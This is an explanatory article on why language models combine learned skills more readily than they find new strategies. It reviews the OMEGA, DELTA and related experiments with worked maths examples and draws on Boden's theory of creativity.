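# Why language models combine learned skills more readily than they find new strategies

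## Three ways a model can go beyond its training

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They generalise when they solve problems that differ from the ones they trained on. Since 2025, researchers have distinguished several kinds of generalisation and measured each in controlled experiments. With suitable training, models often solve problems that combine skills they already have, but the small open models in those experiments scored near zero on problems where every practised method fails.

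A skill here is a procedure that a model can already carry out reliably, such as factoring a polynomial or simulating a rotating box. A strategy is an overall plan for solving a problem, including which skills to use and why they work. Discussing why models recombine skills more readily than they find strategies requires some terms from language model training and from a theory of human creativity that predates language models.

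### Training, sampling and testing

Pretraining comes first. The network reads an enormous body of text, which Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, put at almost the whole of the web, and adjusts its parameters so that each next token gets a high probability given the tokens before it. The probability of a text of T tokens is then the product

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

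and the model generates new text by sampling from these factors one after another. The result continues text and does not yet answer questions. Ask a freshly pretrained model for the capital of France and it may well produce further quiz questions about Germany and Italy, as the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, because quiz questions usually come in lists.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to reproduce worked solutions. In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model generates these solutions itself, and the trainers keep only those with correct answers.

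Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) supplies no solutions at all. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more probable. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, the reward is a fixed amount for a verifiably correct answer and zero for anything else. Most of the experiments start from a model that can already follow instructions, so "base model" will mean the model as it stands before the training stage under study, whatever happened to it earlier. (Some authors keep the phrase for the raw product of pretraining.)

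One complete sampled attempt is a rollout. It usually contains a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Sampling is random, so one rollout can succeed where the next one fails, and a single try can badly understate what a model is able to do. Hence pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

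pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) treats a task as beyond a model when pass@k is zero at a large k, such as 128. This is a reasonable working rule, but it doesn't prove that the model cannot do the task. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@128 of about 72%, so it would fail all 128 attempts at a single problem about 28% of the time.

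The last two terms describe the test problems. An in-distribution test uses new problems of the same sort as the training set, while an out-of-distribution test uses problems that differ from the training set in some specified way. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a mathematics benchmark, controls this difference by generating every problem from one of 40 templates, each with its own measure of complexity, such as the number of vertices of a polygon or the number of rows in a matrix. The researchers can then choose exactly which templates and complexity levels go into training. They also run both tests side by side, which matters because a model that fails the in-distribution test never acquired the skill, so its failure on the out-of-distribution test is not evidence about transfer.

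### From kinds of creativity to kinds of generalisation

The classification behind these benchmarks comes from Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist who used computer programs to think about human creativity. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Boden defines creativity as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas, and says it happens in three ways.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within a "conceptual space", an accepted style of thinking whose mostly unstated rules determine what belongs to it. Sonnets form such a space, and so do the molecules that a chemical theory permits. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compares the explorer to a driver who leaves the motorway for a small road that was always on the map but that the driver had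 never noticed. Transformational creativity alters or drops one of the space's defining rules, which makes possible ideas that the old space excluded. Boden's usual example is benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé changed the rule from open curve to closed curve, and this led to aromatic chemistry.

Machine-learning researchers have borrowed from this scheme selectively. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) bases open-ended tests on the first two forms but not the third. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns all three into search operations for a reasoning model. In OMEGA, Sun and colleagues turned them into three kinds of generalisation, each a relation between a training set and a test set.

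Exploratory generalisation means applying a known strategy to larger or harder problems of the same kind. The experimenters set a complexity cut-off, train the model on problems below it and test it on problems above it.

A model shows compositional generalisation when it solves problems that require combining known skills in a way not seen in training. The training set must include problems that use each skill on its own, but none that need both. OMEGA also requires that applying one skill and then the other not be enough to produce the answer.

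Transformative generalisation is success on problems that need a different strategy because the practised one fails or becomes unworkable. The training and test problems come from the same family and look alike. The training problems must also be hard enough that the model learns the practised strategy before it is tested on problems where that strategy doesn't work.

### One example of each

The exploratory example in OMEGA involves counting rectangles inside a regular octagon. Each side of a rectangle must lie along a chord, meaning a side or diagonal of the octagon. A rectangle needs two parallel chords and two more at right angles to them, and the four crossing points must fall on the chords themselves. The octagon's chords run in eight directions, which make four perpendicular pairs. Two of those pairs give 11 rectangles each and the other two give 9 each, for a total of 40. The test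 problem replaces the octagon with a dodecagon, which has twelve sides. The same method works, but there is much more to keep track of. The dodecagon has six perpendicular pairs of directions, three giving 54 rectangles each and three giving 51 each, for a total of 315.

For the compositional example, the training set holds two sorts of problem. One asks for the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers, such as 21385 and 2961, which is 329. The other asks for the real roots of a polynomial such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240, which factors to give 5, 3 and −4/9. The test problem is to find the GCD of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Factoring gives

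x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4),

and since x³ − 1 and x² − 4 share no factor, the answer is x² + 1.

A lazy combination of the two skills gives the wrong answer here. A solver who finds the real roots of both polynomials, as in training, gets 1 for the first and ±2 for the second. The solver sees no root in common, concludes that the GCD is 1, and misses the shared factor x² + 1, which has no real roots. To get the problem right, the solver has to apply the idea behind the integer skill, collecting common factors, to the polynomials, and look for their factors instead of only their real roots. Euclid's method of repeated division would also work, if the solver thought of dividing polynomials the way one divides integers.

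In the transformative example, the training problems are tasks such as counting the distinct five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's. The natural method is to count them in cases by the number of c's. Each word must have at least one c, because the other letters fill only four places. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, for a total of 130.

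Listing the cases is much harder when the task is to count the words of length n that can be made from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each. At n = 5 there are already 18 ways to divide the places among the letters, each with its own number of arrangements, and the list gets longer as n grows. It is easier to ignore the limits on copies at first, which gives 3ⁿ words, and then subtract the three words that use a single letter n times. The answer is 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 when n = 5.

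Every step in that solution is easier than the steps in the training problems, and any current model can compute a power and subtract. But after practising case lists, the solver lacks the strategy of deliberately counting too many words and then subtracting the extras. The example shows how a model could have all the skills a problem requires and still be far from solving it.

OMEGA's transformative problems vary in how completely they rule out the old method. At n = 5, a patient solver could still reach 240 by listing. In another pair, training teaches the solver to find polynomial roots by testing rational candidates, but the test equation, x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, has no rational root, so that method cannot work. (The substitution x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, a quadratic in t⁵, and the real root is 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5).) The weakest case is a problem about the rank of a matrix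 with ones and zeros in a chequerboard pattern. The intended insight is to write the matrix as a sum of two simple pieces, but the matrix has only two distinct rows, so ordinary row reduction, the method from training, solves it almost immediately. A correct answer to this problem is therefore no evidence of a new strategy, and one would have to read the chain of thought to see which method the model used.

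DELTA, the programming benchmark in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tests the three kinds in code. The model writes programs that simulate balls bouncing in a box. The exploratory test uses smaller boxes with more frequent collisions. For the compositional test, Sun and colleagues train the model on rotating boxes and rotating objects separately, then test it on problems where both rotate. The transformative test uses special starting conditions that lead to perfectly periodic motion.

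### Where the borrowed terms part from Boden's

Transformative generalisation is weaker than Boden's transformation. Kekulé's work was transformative in Boden's sense because it changed what could count as a molecule. A solver who writes 3ⁿ − 3 is only using a subtraction that combinatorics always allowed.

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, separates the rules that define a conceptual space (R) from the technique a particular creator uses to move through it (T). An expert organist and a struggling student who both harmonise a chorale under Bach's rules share R but differ in T. The rules may allow some points that a given technique cannot reach, and a new technique may reach them without any change to the rules. The transformative tests require a change of T, whereas Boden's third form is a change of R. *Universe of Thoughts*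 is closer to Boden, since its third operation changes the rules or assumptions that determine which solutions are admissible.

The borrowed word can still be defended. Boden writes about the conceptual spaces in a person's own mind, so if training has left a model with exactly one way of counting words, subtraction might be as unavailable to it as rings were to the chemists. Wiggins also grants that an outside observer often cannot tell the two kinds of change apart, and Boden admits that there is no clear line between exploring a space and transforming it, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows structures that were impossible before. But this defence depends on the method having been absent from the model, which is very hard to establish.

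The weaker notion has a large practical advantage because a program can grade it. Franceschelli and Musolesi call testing for transformational creativity an open and potentially unsolvable problem, partly because whoever designs such a test must first imagine the enlarged space, which is already a highly creative act. So a model that scores near zero on a transformative test has failed at something easier than what Kekulé did, and a high score would not show that a model could do what he did.

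The other terms borrowed from Boden have also changed meaning. Exploration, for Boden, includes discovering the potential and limits of a style, while exploratory generalisation only requires the same method to work on bigger problems. In 2009 Boden judged combination the hardest of the three forms for computers, which seems to be the opposite of the recent findings. Boden's reason was that a program can pair ideas endlessly, but picking out the valuable pairs takes a rich store of knowledge about the world. A compositional test removes that difficulty, because the problem determines which skills are relevant and an answer key removes the need to judge value. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) describes combinatorial creativity and compositional generalisation as largely overlapping but not identical, since creative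 combinations have to be unfamiliar and require open-ended evaluation.

### New to whom?

Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them ("P-creative") from ideas that are new in history ("H-creative"). The benchmarks test only for P-creative ideas. For example, counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is an old textbook trick, but a model that used it unprompted, without having seen it before, would be P-creative, like a bright pupil who works it out alone.

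Experimenters control part of that history because they write the fine-tuning set, and the labels change when they change the set. For example, OMEGA classifies the dodecagon problem as exploratory for a model that has practised on octagons, and as compositional for one that has practised on rotated polygons and on counting patterns in strings of letters.

The rest of the model's training is pretraining, which the experiment does not control. Finding the GCD of two polynomials is a standard algebra exercise, so a model trained on much of the internet has very probably seen worked solutions. In DELTA, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that OMEGA's mathematics can plausibly appear in pretraining data. Even where the data are public, finding no copies of the test problems would not show that the trick was new to the model, because it could have learned the trick from a quite different problem.

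Improvement during fine-tuning is also weak evidence that the fine-tuning taught the model anything. Dziri (2025), in a blog post accompanying the *OMEGA* benchmark, cites another group's experiment in which RLVR raised the accuracy of Qwen models, a family of open models from Alibaba, by more than ten percentage points even when the reward was random or incorrect. A random reward carries no information about mathematics. Dziri thinks the training brought out reasoning patterns that the models had already acquired in pretraining.

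One response is to construct a task that the pretraining data almost certainly lack. For DELTA, Sun and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The original solutions survived only as images on old websites. The researchers invented a text notation for the factories and replaced the game's puzzles with new families of puzzles. They kept the restriction to two types of working part, which rules out most of the usual programming tricks. The case for novelty is about as strong as any yet made, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers say the underlying logic resembles the construction of finite-state automata, simple abstract machines that computer science students learn about, so a model may already know some of the ideas behind the puzzles.

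Uncertainty about what was in the pretraining data mostly weakens reports of success. A model that passes a transformative or compositional test may have remembered the method from pretraining, so the pass is weaker evidence than it seems. Earlier exposure wouldn't explain a failure and, if anything, would make it more surprising.

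## The experiments that measured the gap

Most of the evidence comes from two controlled studies by Sun and colleagues, OMEGA (June 2025) and DELTA (September 2025). In each, they trained a small open model on a few narrow types of problem, then tested it on more problems of those types, harder versions, combinations, and problems meant to need a new strategy. In both studies, the training helped with moderately harder problems but hardly at all with those meant to need a new strategy. Models mostly failed at combinations in OMEGA's math problems but mostly succeeded in DELTA's programming problems.

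### OMEGA: two skills, or one practised method

OMEGA's training runs start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with about seven billion parameters, and use GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. The model samples a group of rollouts for each problem (64 in OMEGA), and GRPO makes the rollouts that score above the group average more probable. If all 64 fail, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. So Sun and colleagues trained on the two easiest of five complexity levels, where the model already succeeded sometimes, but less than half the time.

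Each run used 1,000 problems. In the composition runs, half the problems came from each of two skills. The in-distribution and exploratory tests had 100 problems each, while the compositional and transformative tests had only 20 to 50 per setting.

Exploratory transfer occurred, but its size varied by task. It was strongest on Zebra Logic, puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house. The training puzzles had at most three people and three attributes, and the harder test had four. The model started at about 30% accuracy and gained 61 percentage points on new puzzles of the trained size and 53 points on the larger ones. In geometry it gained 31 points in-distribution but only 8 out-of-distribution. On finding the greatest common divisor of two integers, accuracy at level 3 (numbers of 15 to 20 digits) rose from 6% to 10%. When training was extended to level 4, accuracy at level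 5 stayed at 3%.

Results were worse for composition. Training usually made the model good at the separate skills, often with accuracy above 69%, but in most settings its accuracy on problems that combined them rose by about 6 points or less. It did not rise at all on the GCD of two polynomials.

Two pairs of skills did better, and Sun and colleagues retrained the model with substitute skills to find out why. One pair was counting the pieces of a rotated polygon and counting letter patterns in random words. After practice on both, accuracy on the composed problems (counting rectangles inside a polygon) rose from 5% to 20%. Replacing one or the other with a neighbouring skill gave only 10% or 7%, and replacing both with unrelated skills gave 2%. The other pair was matrix rank and a type of shuffling probability. Practice on both raised accuracy on their composed problems from 30% to 38%, while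 practice on two unrelated skills lowered it to 12%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two practised skills have to fit together conceptually. That seems plausible, but the tests had only 20 to 50 problems, so the second pair's 8-point gain amounts to between two and four problems.

On the transformative tests the trained model often scored 0%. Two settings did something else, and neither is a case of a new strategy.

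In one experiment, the model practised finding the rank of ordinary matrices and improved by 56 points. On the chequerboard matrices of the transformative test, its accuracy fell by 30 points from 70%. Sun and colleagues think the training reinforced a habit at the expense of alternatives. It may have, but the model didn't need an alternative here, because row reduction also works on chequerboards. A model could also do well by recalling one number, since the rank is 2 for every chequerboard larger than a single cell. The fall shows that training damaged something, but it's much less clear that it damaged a strategy.

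The other exception is a geometry setting where accuracy rose by 10 points, the only notable gain on this axis. Sun and colleagues examined the rollouts and found that the model still used the naive method and succeeded on variants simple enough for that method to work.

### A quintic that needs a substitution

The transformative problem that most clearly defeats its practised method is the equation

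x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0.

The practised method is to test the possible rational roots, which here are only ±1, ±2 and ±4. The left side is 27 at x = 1, larger at 2 and 4, and negative at −1, −2 and −4. None of these is a root, so there is no factor to divide out.

The intended idea is to write x as t + a/t and choose a so that most of the terms cancel. Expanding gives

x³ = t³ + 3at + 3a²/t + a³/t³

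x⁵ = t⁵ + 5at³ + 10a²t + 10a³/t + 5a⁴/t³ + a⁵/t⁵.

In x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x, the coefficient of t³ is 5a + 10, which vanishes when a = −2. The coefficient of t is then 10a² + 30a + 20 = 40 − 60 + 20 = 0, and the terms in 1/t and 1/t³ vanish as well. What remains is

t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4.

With u = t⁵ this becomes u² − 4u − 32 = 0, so u is 8 or −4. (OMEGA's own table calls the result a quadratic in t², which is a slip for t⁵.) Taking u = 8 gives t = 8^(1/5), and therefore

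x = 8^(1/5) − 2/8^(1/5) = 8^(1/5) − 4^(1/5) ≈ 0.196.

The other value of u gives the same x. The original equation has no other real roots because its left side increases everywhere.

Each line of this is school algebra. The difficulty is in thinking of the substitution, which works only because the coefficients are special. For an equation x⁵ + px³ + qx = c, the same cancellation requires q = p²/5, and here 20 = 10²/5. A solver who doesn't know the trick has to suspect a hidden structure that most quintics lack. So this problem requires a different strategy, but it is also hard, and that difficulty matters when interpreting a score of zero.

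### DELTA: programs for bouncing balls

In DELTA's transfer study, Sun and colleagues had the model write programs rather than answers. Each problem describes a scene of polygonal boxes with polygonal balls inside them, and the model writes a function that returns the position of every ball at any requested time. The physics engine Box2D supplies the correct positions. The program earns a reward only if it passes every test.

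The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is smaller than OMEGA's model but from a newer generation. It trained on 6,000 scenes at the easiest level, 1,000 from each of six families: a spinning ball, a rotating box, a moving box, gravity, several boxes, and several balls. It received almost no reward for about 200 training steps, and then its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70%.

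After training, the model solved 70–85% of new scenes at the trained level, 50–75% one level up (smaller boxes, more sides, faster balls), 15–50% two levels up, and under 10% three levels up. The exploratory results resemble OMEGA's, with good transfer to slightly harder problems but little to much harder ones.

The compositional results differ sharply from OMEGA's. The model passed 60–70% of scenes that combined two features it had been trained on only separately, up from almost none before training. These scenes included a box that both rotates and moves, and a moving box with gravity.

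For the transformative test, Sun and colleagues built scenes in which the motion repeats exactly. Imagine two squares, one inside the other, sharing a centre and turning together, with a ball flying straight from a wall of the outer square to the facing wall of the inner one. Suppose the gap is 100 metres and the ball covers it in one second. If the squares make a quarter turn every second, then each time the ball arrives it meets a wall at exactly the angle of the last one, bounces straight back, and shuttles along the same line for ever. For polygons with n sides, whose corners lie at distances R and r from the centre, a ball of speed v crosses the gap in

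t = (R − r) · cos(π/n) / v,

and the motion repeats when the angular velocity ω satisfies ωt = 2πk/n for some whole number k. In other words, the polygons turn by a whole number of sides during each flight. A solver who notices this can write down the ball's position at any time without simulating the collisions. The trained model's scores on such scenes stayed near zero.

Sun and colleagues say these scenes demand the discovery of new invariants. But periodic scenes obey the same laws of motion as all the others, so a correct general simulator should get them right even without using their symmetry as a shortcut. The trained model's programs may have failed for lack of an insight, or because of more ordinary problems, such as code that mishandles an inner wall or small timing errors that add up over many bounces. Sun and colleagues report the scores but not what the failed programs did,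 so the near-zero result is weaker evidence about strategy than the quintic would be.

### Why the two studies disagree about composition

Sun and colleagues offer their own explanation. They argue that composition in programs is structural and involves merging modules, while composition in OMEGA's problems is strategic and requires inventing new reasoning steps.

In the bouncing-ball problems, the angle of a rotating box at time t is its starting angle plus ωt, and gravity adds ½gt² to a ball's fall. Neither formula depends on the other, and the collision code works for any positions of the walls and balls, so a programmer can handle both effects by including both formulas. Finding the GCD of two polynomials, however, requires the solver to adapt one of the practised skills, because combining them unchanged isn't enough.

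This explanation is probably partly right, but Sun and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, and the studies differ in several other ways that could produce the same contrast.

One is how well the model had learned the parts. DELTA's model could handle most single-feature scenes. In OMEGA's pairing of polygon rotation with letter patterns, practice raised accuracy on rotation by nearly 70 points but brought letter patterns only from 6% to 22%. A model can hardly be blamed for failing to combine a skill that it gets right about one time in five. (Oddly, this was the pair with the largest composed gain.)

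DELTA's model also practiced more broadly, on six features and 6,000 problems, compared with two skills and 1,000 problems in an OMEGA run. Every DELTA prompt has the same form, a full scene description with a request for a function that handles it, which encourages the model to learn one general simulator. If it did, a box that both rotates and moves would be just another input, and the compositional test would be closer to an in-distribution test than its name suggests. OMEGA's rule against merely chaining skills might have excluded such a test.

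Neither study varies one of these factors while holding the rest fixed. Together, they show that "composition" covers tasks of very different difficulty. Small models can manage tasks whose parts fit together unchanged, but the poor OMEGA scores come from tasks where at least one part has to change.

### Are the transformative problems new, or just hard?

Comparing the axes is fair only if the transformative problems are about as hard as the others, apart from needing a new strategy. OMEGA does not establish this, because its compositional and transformative problems have no assigned complexity level, although Sun and colleagues varied the parameters to cover a range. The sample problems published for the seven transformative settings show how much the settings differ.

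| Family | Practised method | Sample test problem | Does the practised method still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix rank | Row reduction | Rank of a chequerboard matrix | Yes, almost at once |
| Integration | Expand, then integrate each term | Integral of (1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴)(1 − x + x² − x³ + x⁴) | Yes, the odd powers cancel in the expansion |
| Circles | Build each point with coordinates | Distance reached after five circles, each built on the last | Yes, five steps give 7 + 3√2 |
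| Blocked grid | Sort paths into cases, or search | Paths across a 10 × 10 grid with a wall that has one gap | Yes, a cell-by-cell count gives 10 |
| Letter arrangements | List the cases | Words of length n with n − 1 copies of three letters | For small n |
| Polynomial roots | Test rational candidates | x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 | No |
| Function intersections | Casework on signs | Crossings of two folded waves | Only with hundreds of cases |

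In four of the seven samples, then, a patient solver could finish with the old method. A correct answer in those settings is no evidence that the model found a new strategy, as the circles showed, nor is a wrong answer evidence that it lacked one, because the old method could have led to the correct answer.

The last row has the opposite problem, because a solver could abandon the practised method, find the strategy that Sun and colleagues had in mind, and still score zero. The task is to count the points where the curves y = 4g(f(sin 2πx)) and x = 4g(f(cos 3πy)) meet, where f(x) = ||x| − ½| and g(x) = ||x| − ¼|. The intended strategy is to replace casework with counting strokes, which are full sweeps of a curve between 0 and 1. The first curve makes 16 strokes as x runs from 0 to 1, and the second makes 24 as y runs from 0 to 1. Counting one crossing for each pair of strokes gives 16 × 24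 = 384. The correct answer is 385, because two strokes near the corner (1, 1) cross twice, once at the corner and once about 0.0002 away from it.

The compositional problems also vary, and some are surprisingly easy. In one, a circle of radius 4 moves with its centre at (t, t²), and the task is to find when it first touches the x-axis. That happens when t² = 4, so t = 2. This problem is much simpler than the function-intersection problems used to train one of the two skills it combines.

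Giving the same problems to stronger models that never went through the narrow practice helps separate difficulty from novelty. Sun and colleagues did this in OMEGA with four leading models of early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. The two OpenAI models did best on the composed problems, particularly those on matrix rank and polynomials. On the transformative problems, all four models struggled with function intersections and some of the polynomial problems. These models had not just been trained on casework or rational candidates, so difficulty probably explains at least part of the small model's failure on those two families. They are also the two families whose samples most clearly rule out the old method.

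The same four models also lost accuracy as OMEGA's ordinary problems got more complex, from near-perfect scores at the lowest levels to near zero at the highest. Arithmetic mistakes don't explain all of the decline. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on matrix rank, the share of text spent on calculation fell from about 65% at level 1 to under 40% at level 7, and guesses about the answer replaced it. Token limits don't explain the decline either, at least on problems about distributing letters among boxes. A typical level-6 problem of that kind needs roughly 21,000 tokens of systematic working, well within every model's limit, but dozens of attempts produced no correct answer.

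DELTA compares strong models on the six ordinary families but not on the periodic scenes. GPT-5 scored highest, with about 80% on the easiest scenes with several balls but only about 30% on the easiest scenes with several boxes. The trained 4-billion-parameter model passed 60–70% of scenes that had several of both. Training on six thousand practice problems evidently helped more here than general ability did, which is a reason not to infer large models' scores from those of small models, or the reverse. The strong models tested are also more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems would do on either benchmark.

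The small test sets also add uncertainty. If a model solves none of 20 problems, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence), or about 6% if it solves none of 50. Both studies report average accuracy instead of pass@k, so a new strategy that appeared in one rollout out of a hundred would look like a score of zero.

### A finer scale of distance

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, measured transfer in a way that avoids some of these problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 competitive programming problems, then tested it on four sets of 64 variants, with each set further from the originals than the last. The first set has the same problems but requires programs in C++ instead of Python. The second keeps the underlying tasks, with the same inputs, outputs and tests, but presents them through completely different stories.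 The third contains different problems from the same algorithmic categories, and the fourth contains recent problems chosen without regard to the originals.

A method that learns the training problems more thoroughly will often transfer better for that reason alone, which confounds most comparisons of training methods. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO at points in training when both solved the same share of the original problems. The table gives the share of attempts that passed when both methods solved about 60% of those problems.

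| Test | Average difficulty rating | Before training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 1706 | 26% | 61% | 60% |
| Same problem in C++ | 1706 | 24% | 41% | 54% |
| Same task, new story | 1736 | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| Same category, different problem | 1905 | 24% | 19% | 33% |
| Unrelated problem | 2076 | 22% | 22% | 35% |

Here too, difficulty ratings rise with distance. But the untrained model's scores, a baseline that OMEGA's axes lack, fall only slightly, from 29% at most to 22%. The trained model's drop in scores therefore reflects distance much more than difficulty.

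The drop is also steeper than it first appears, because GRPO added 13 points even on unrelated problems. That gain presumably reflects a general improvement at competitive programming rather than anything learned from a particular example. The gain on retold problems was only 10 points, so it shows no transfer from the originals. Only the C++ versions clearly benefited from the model's practice on the same problems. With longer training, when the model solved 80% of the originals, it gained 21 points on retold problems and 15 on unrelated ones, so some of what it had learned eventually transferred to the retold versions.

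Zhang and colleagues also examined the failures. Both kinds of training made the model less likely to pick the wrong algorithm for the original problems. When the story changed, the GRPO model kept most of that improvement and the fine-tuned model lost nearly all of it. Apparently the fine-tuned model had learned which algorithm went with which wording. Its C++ also failed to compile 17.6% of the time, against 5.5% for GRPO, perhaps because copying Python solutions had interfered with its knowledge of C++. With rejection fine-tuning on the model's own solutions, the rate was 6.8%, and performance held up better on distant problems.

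When the researchers added the key idea or some pseudocode to the training problems, GRPO reached the 60% mark in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170. Compared with models trained without these hints, the resulting models did about as well on the C++ and retold versions but worse on different problems.

The same gap appeared without any training when Zhang and colleagues put the solved original problem in the prompt as an example and tested the model on the variants. With a code-only example, the model solved 64% of the retold problems. Adding pseudocode and a hint that the two problems shared an algorithm raised this to 80%. With either prompt, the model solved about 10% of different problems from the same category, fewer than it solved with no example.

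Some of the differences between methods depend on scale. With 256 training problems instead of 64, GRPO still led on the C++ versions and had a smaller lead on the retold problems, but all the methods scored about the same on the two most distant sets. The same happened with a Llama-based model with eight billion parameters.

None of the tests in this study is designed to require a new strategy. A retold problem has exactly the same solution as its original, and the model only has to recognise it. Yet a good part of the loss occurs in these tests, where the model has just practised the right strategy and the problem merely looks different. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple picture of a sharp drop in performance between composition and transformation.

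### What counts as a different strategy

All of these experiments infer strategy from accuracy, and OMEGA's circles show how that can mislead. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried to observe the strategies directly. For each of 240 questions from six benchmarks, they sampled 16 answers from Qwen3-14B-Base and 16 from the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. A language model then described the approach in each answer and grouped answers that shared a representation of the problem and a key mechanism, ignoring differences in notation or arithmetic.

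The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers to the same question. In one programming problem about finding one pattern near another, all 16 of the original model's answers compared positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

Accuracy alone would reveal neither change. But an approach's absence from 16 samples is weak evidence that it is new. An approach that the original model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers about 44% of the time, and a second batch of 16 from the same model would surely contain some approaches that the first batch lacked. Binary search is also familiar to a model trained on code. The method is still a clear improvement for this question, and on OMEGA's transformative problems it could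 distinguish a model that never tries a new approach from one that tries it and makes a mistake.

It would still leave a difficulty that affects the whole classification. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) points out that people can break a problem down at different levels of abstraction, so the number of steps the problem combines depends on the level they choose. Whether a solution combines old skills or uses a new strategy depends on the same choice. Counting all the words and subtracting the forbidden ones is a new strategy if the known skills are "listing cases" and "adding them up", but a combination if they include "computing a power" and "subtracting a part from a whole". OMEGA settles the matter by stipulation, through its choice of templates, and a different set could move some problems from one axis to the other even if the problems stayed the same.

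## What training makes a model combine its skills

In OMEGA and DELTA, Sun and colleagues trained models on separate skills and then tested them on combinations. Later experiments also varied the training, and found that practice on some combinations usually makes a model better at others, often by a wide margin, while more practice on the separate skills adds little. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if the model has seen no worked examples of doing so.

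### Functions with meaningless names

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a task that could not have appeared in the model's pretraining data. They wrote 25 short functions that transform strings of letters. One removes vowels, another removes adjacent repeats, and others sort, rotate or interlace letters. Each function has a meaningless name, such as func_2 or func_16, so the model can't infer from the name what the function does.

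A skill here is the ability to predict one function's output. Composed problems nest the functions, and the order matters. For example, func_2 removes vowels and func_16 removes adjacent repeats, so

func_16(func_2("seas")) = func_16("ss") = "s"

func_2(func_16("seas")) = func_2("seas") = "ss".

The solver has to start with the innermost function and carry each intermediate string to the next one.

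Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, solved single-function problems with the function's code in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the roughly 116,000 resulting examples. This is rejection fine-tuning (RFT), except that the model had to remember what each function does, because the code did not appear in any prompt from then on.

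In the second stage, the researchers trained copies of this model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the correct final string. One copy trained on single functions, one on pairs, and one on an equal mix of both. The researchers used some of the functions for this training and built the test problems from the rest. The copies had therefore learned the test functions in the first stage but had never been trained on combinations of them.

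Practice on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on pairs stayed below 25%, and on three or more functions it was near zero. After practice on pairs, the model solved 64% of the new pairs, and its accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four. The mixed practice gave similar results.

Errors on the individual functions don't explain why the first copy failed. If it had applied three functions in turn and got each one right 90% of the time, it would have solved about 0.9³, or 73%, of the three-function problems. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because intermediate strings can be longer and more unusual than the ones it practiced on. Yuan and colleagues used another language model to classify the answers to three-function problems, and found that the first copy ignored the composition in more than half of its answers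 and misread how the functions fitted together in over 35%.

In one of their examples, the task is to join func_7 of "vptqj" and "nar" to func_2 of "xbh". Func_7 interlaces two strings and func_2 removes vowels, of which "xbh" has none, so the answer is "vnpatrqj" followed by "xbh". The model from the first stage interlaced the two strings and stopped there. The copy that had practised single functions mentioned func_2 but got its input wrong and left "xbh" out of the answer. The copy that had practised pairs no longer ignored the composition, and most of its remaining failures came from mistakes on individual functions.

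The researchers also tried several rounds of RFT on the same pairs. The model reached only 15% on new pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on three functions, so the training method mattered as well as the composed problems. The reason is unclear. Both RFT and reinforcement learning make successful solutions more probable, but reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less probable and updates the model after every small batch. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

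A model can learn to combine skills even when it trains only on separate ones. DELTA's model practised only separate features, and it still solved most of the scenes that combined them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that OMEGA's composition results were weak because its model trained only on separate skills and so had no incentive to combine them, which may be right in that case.

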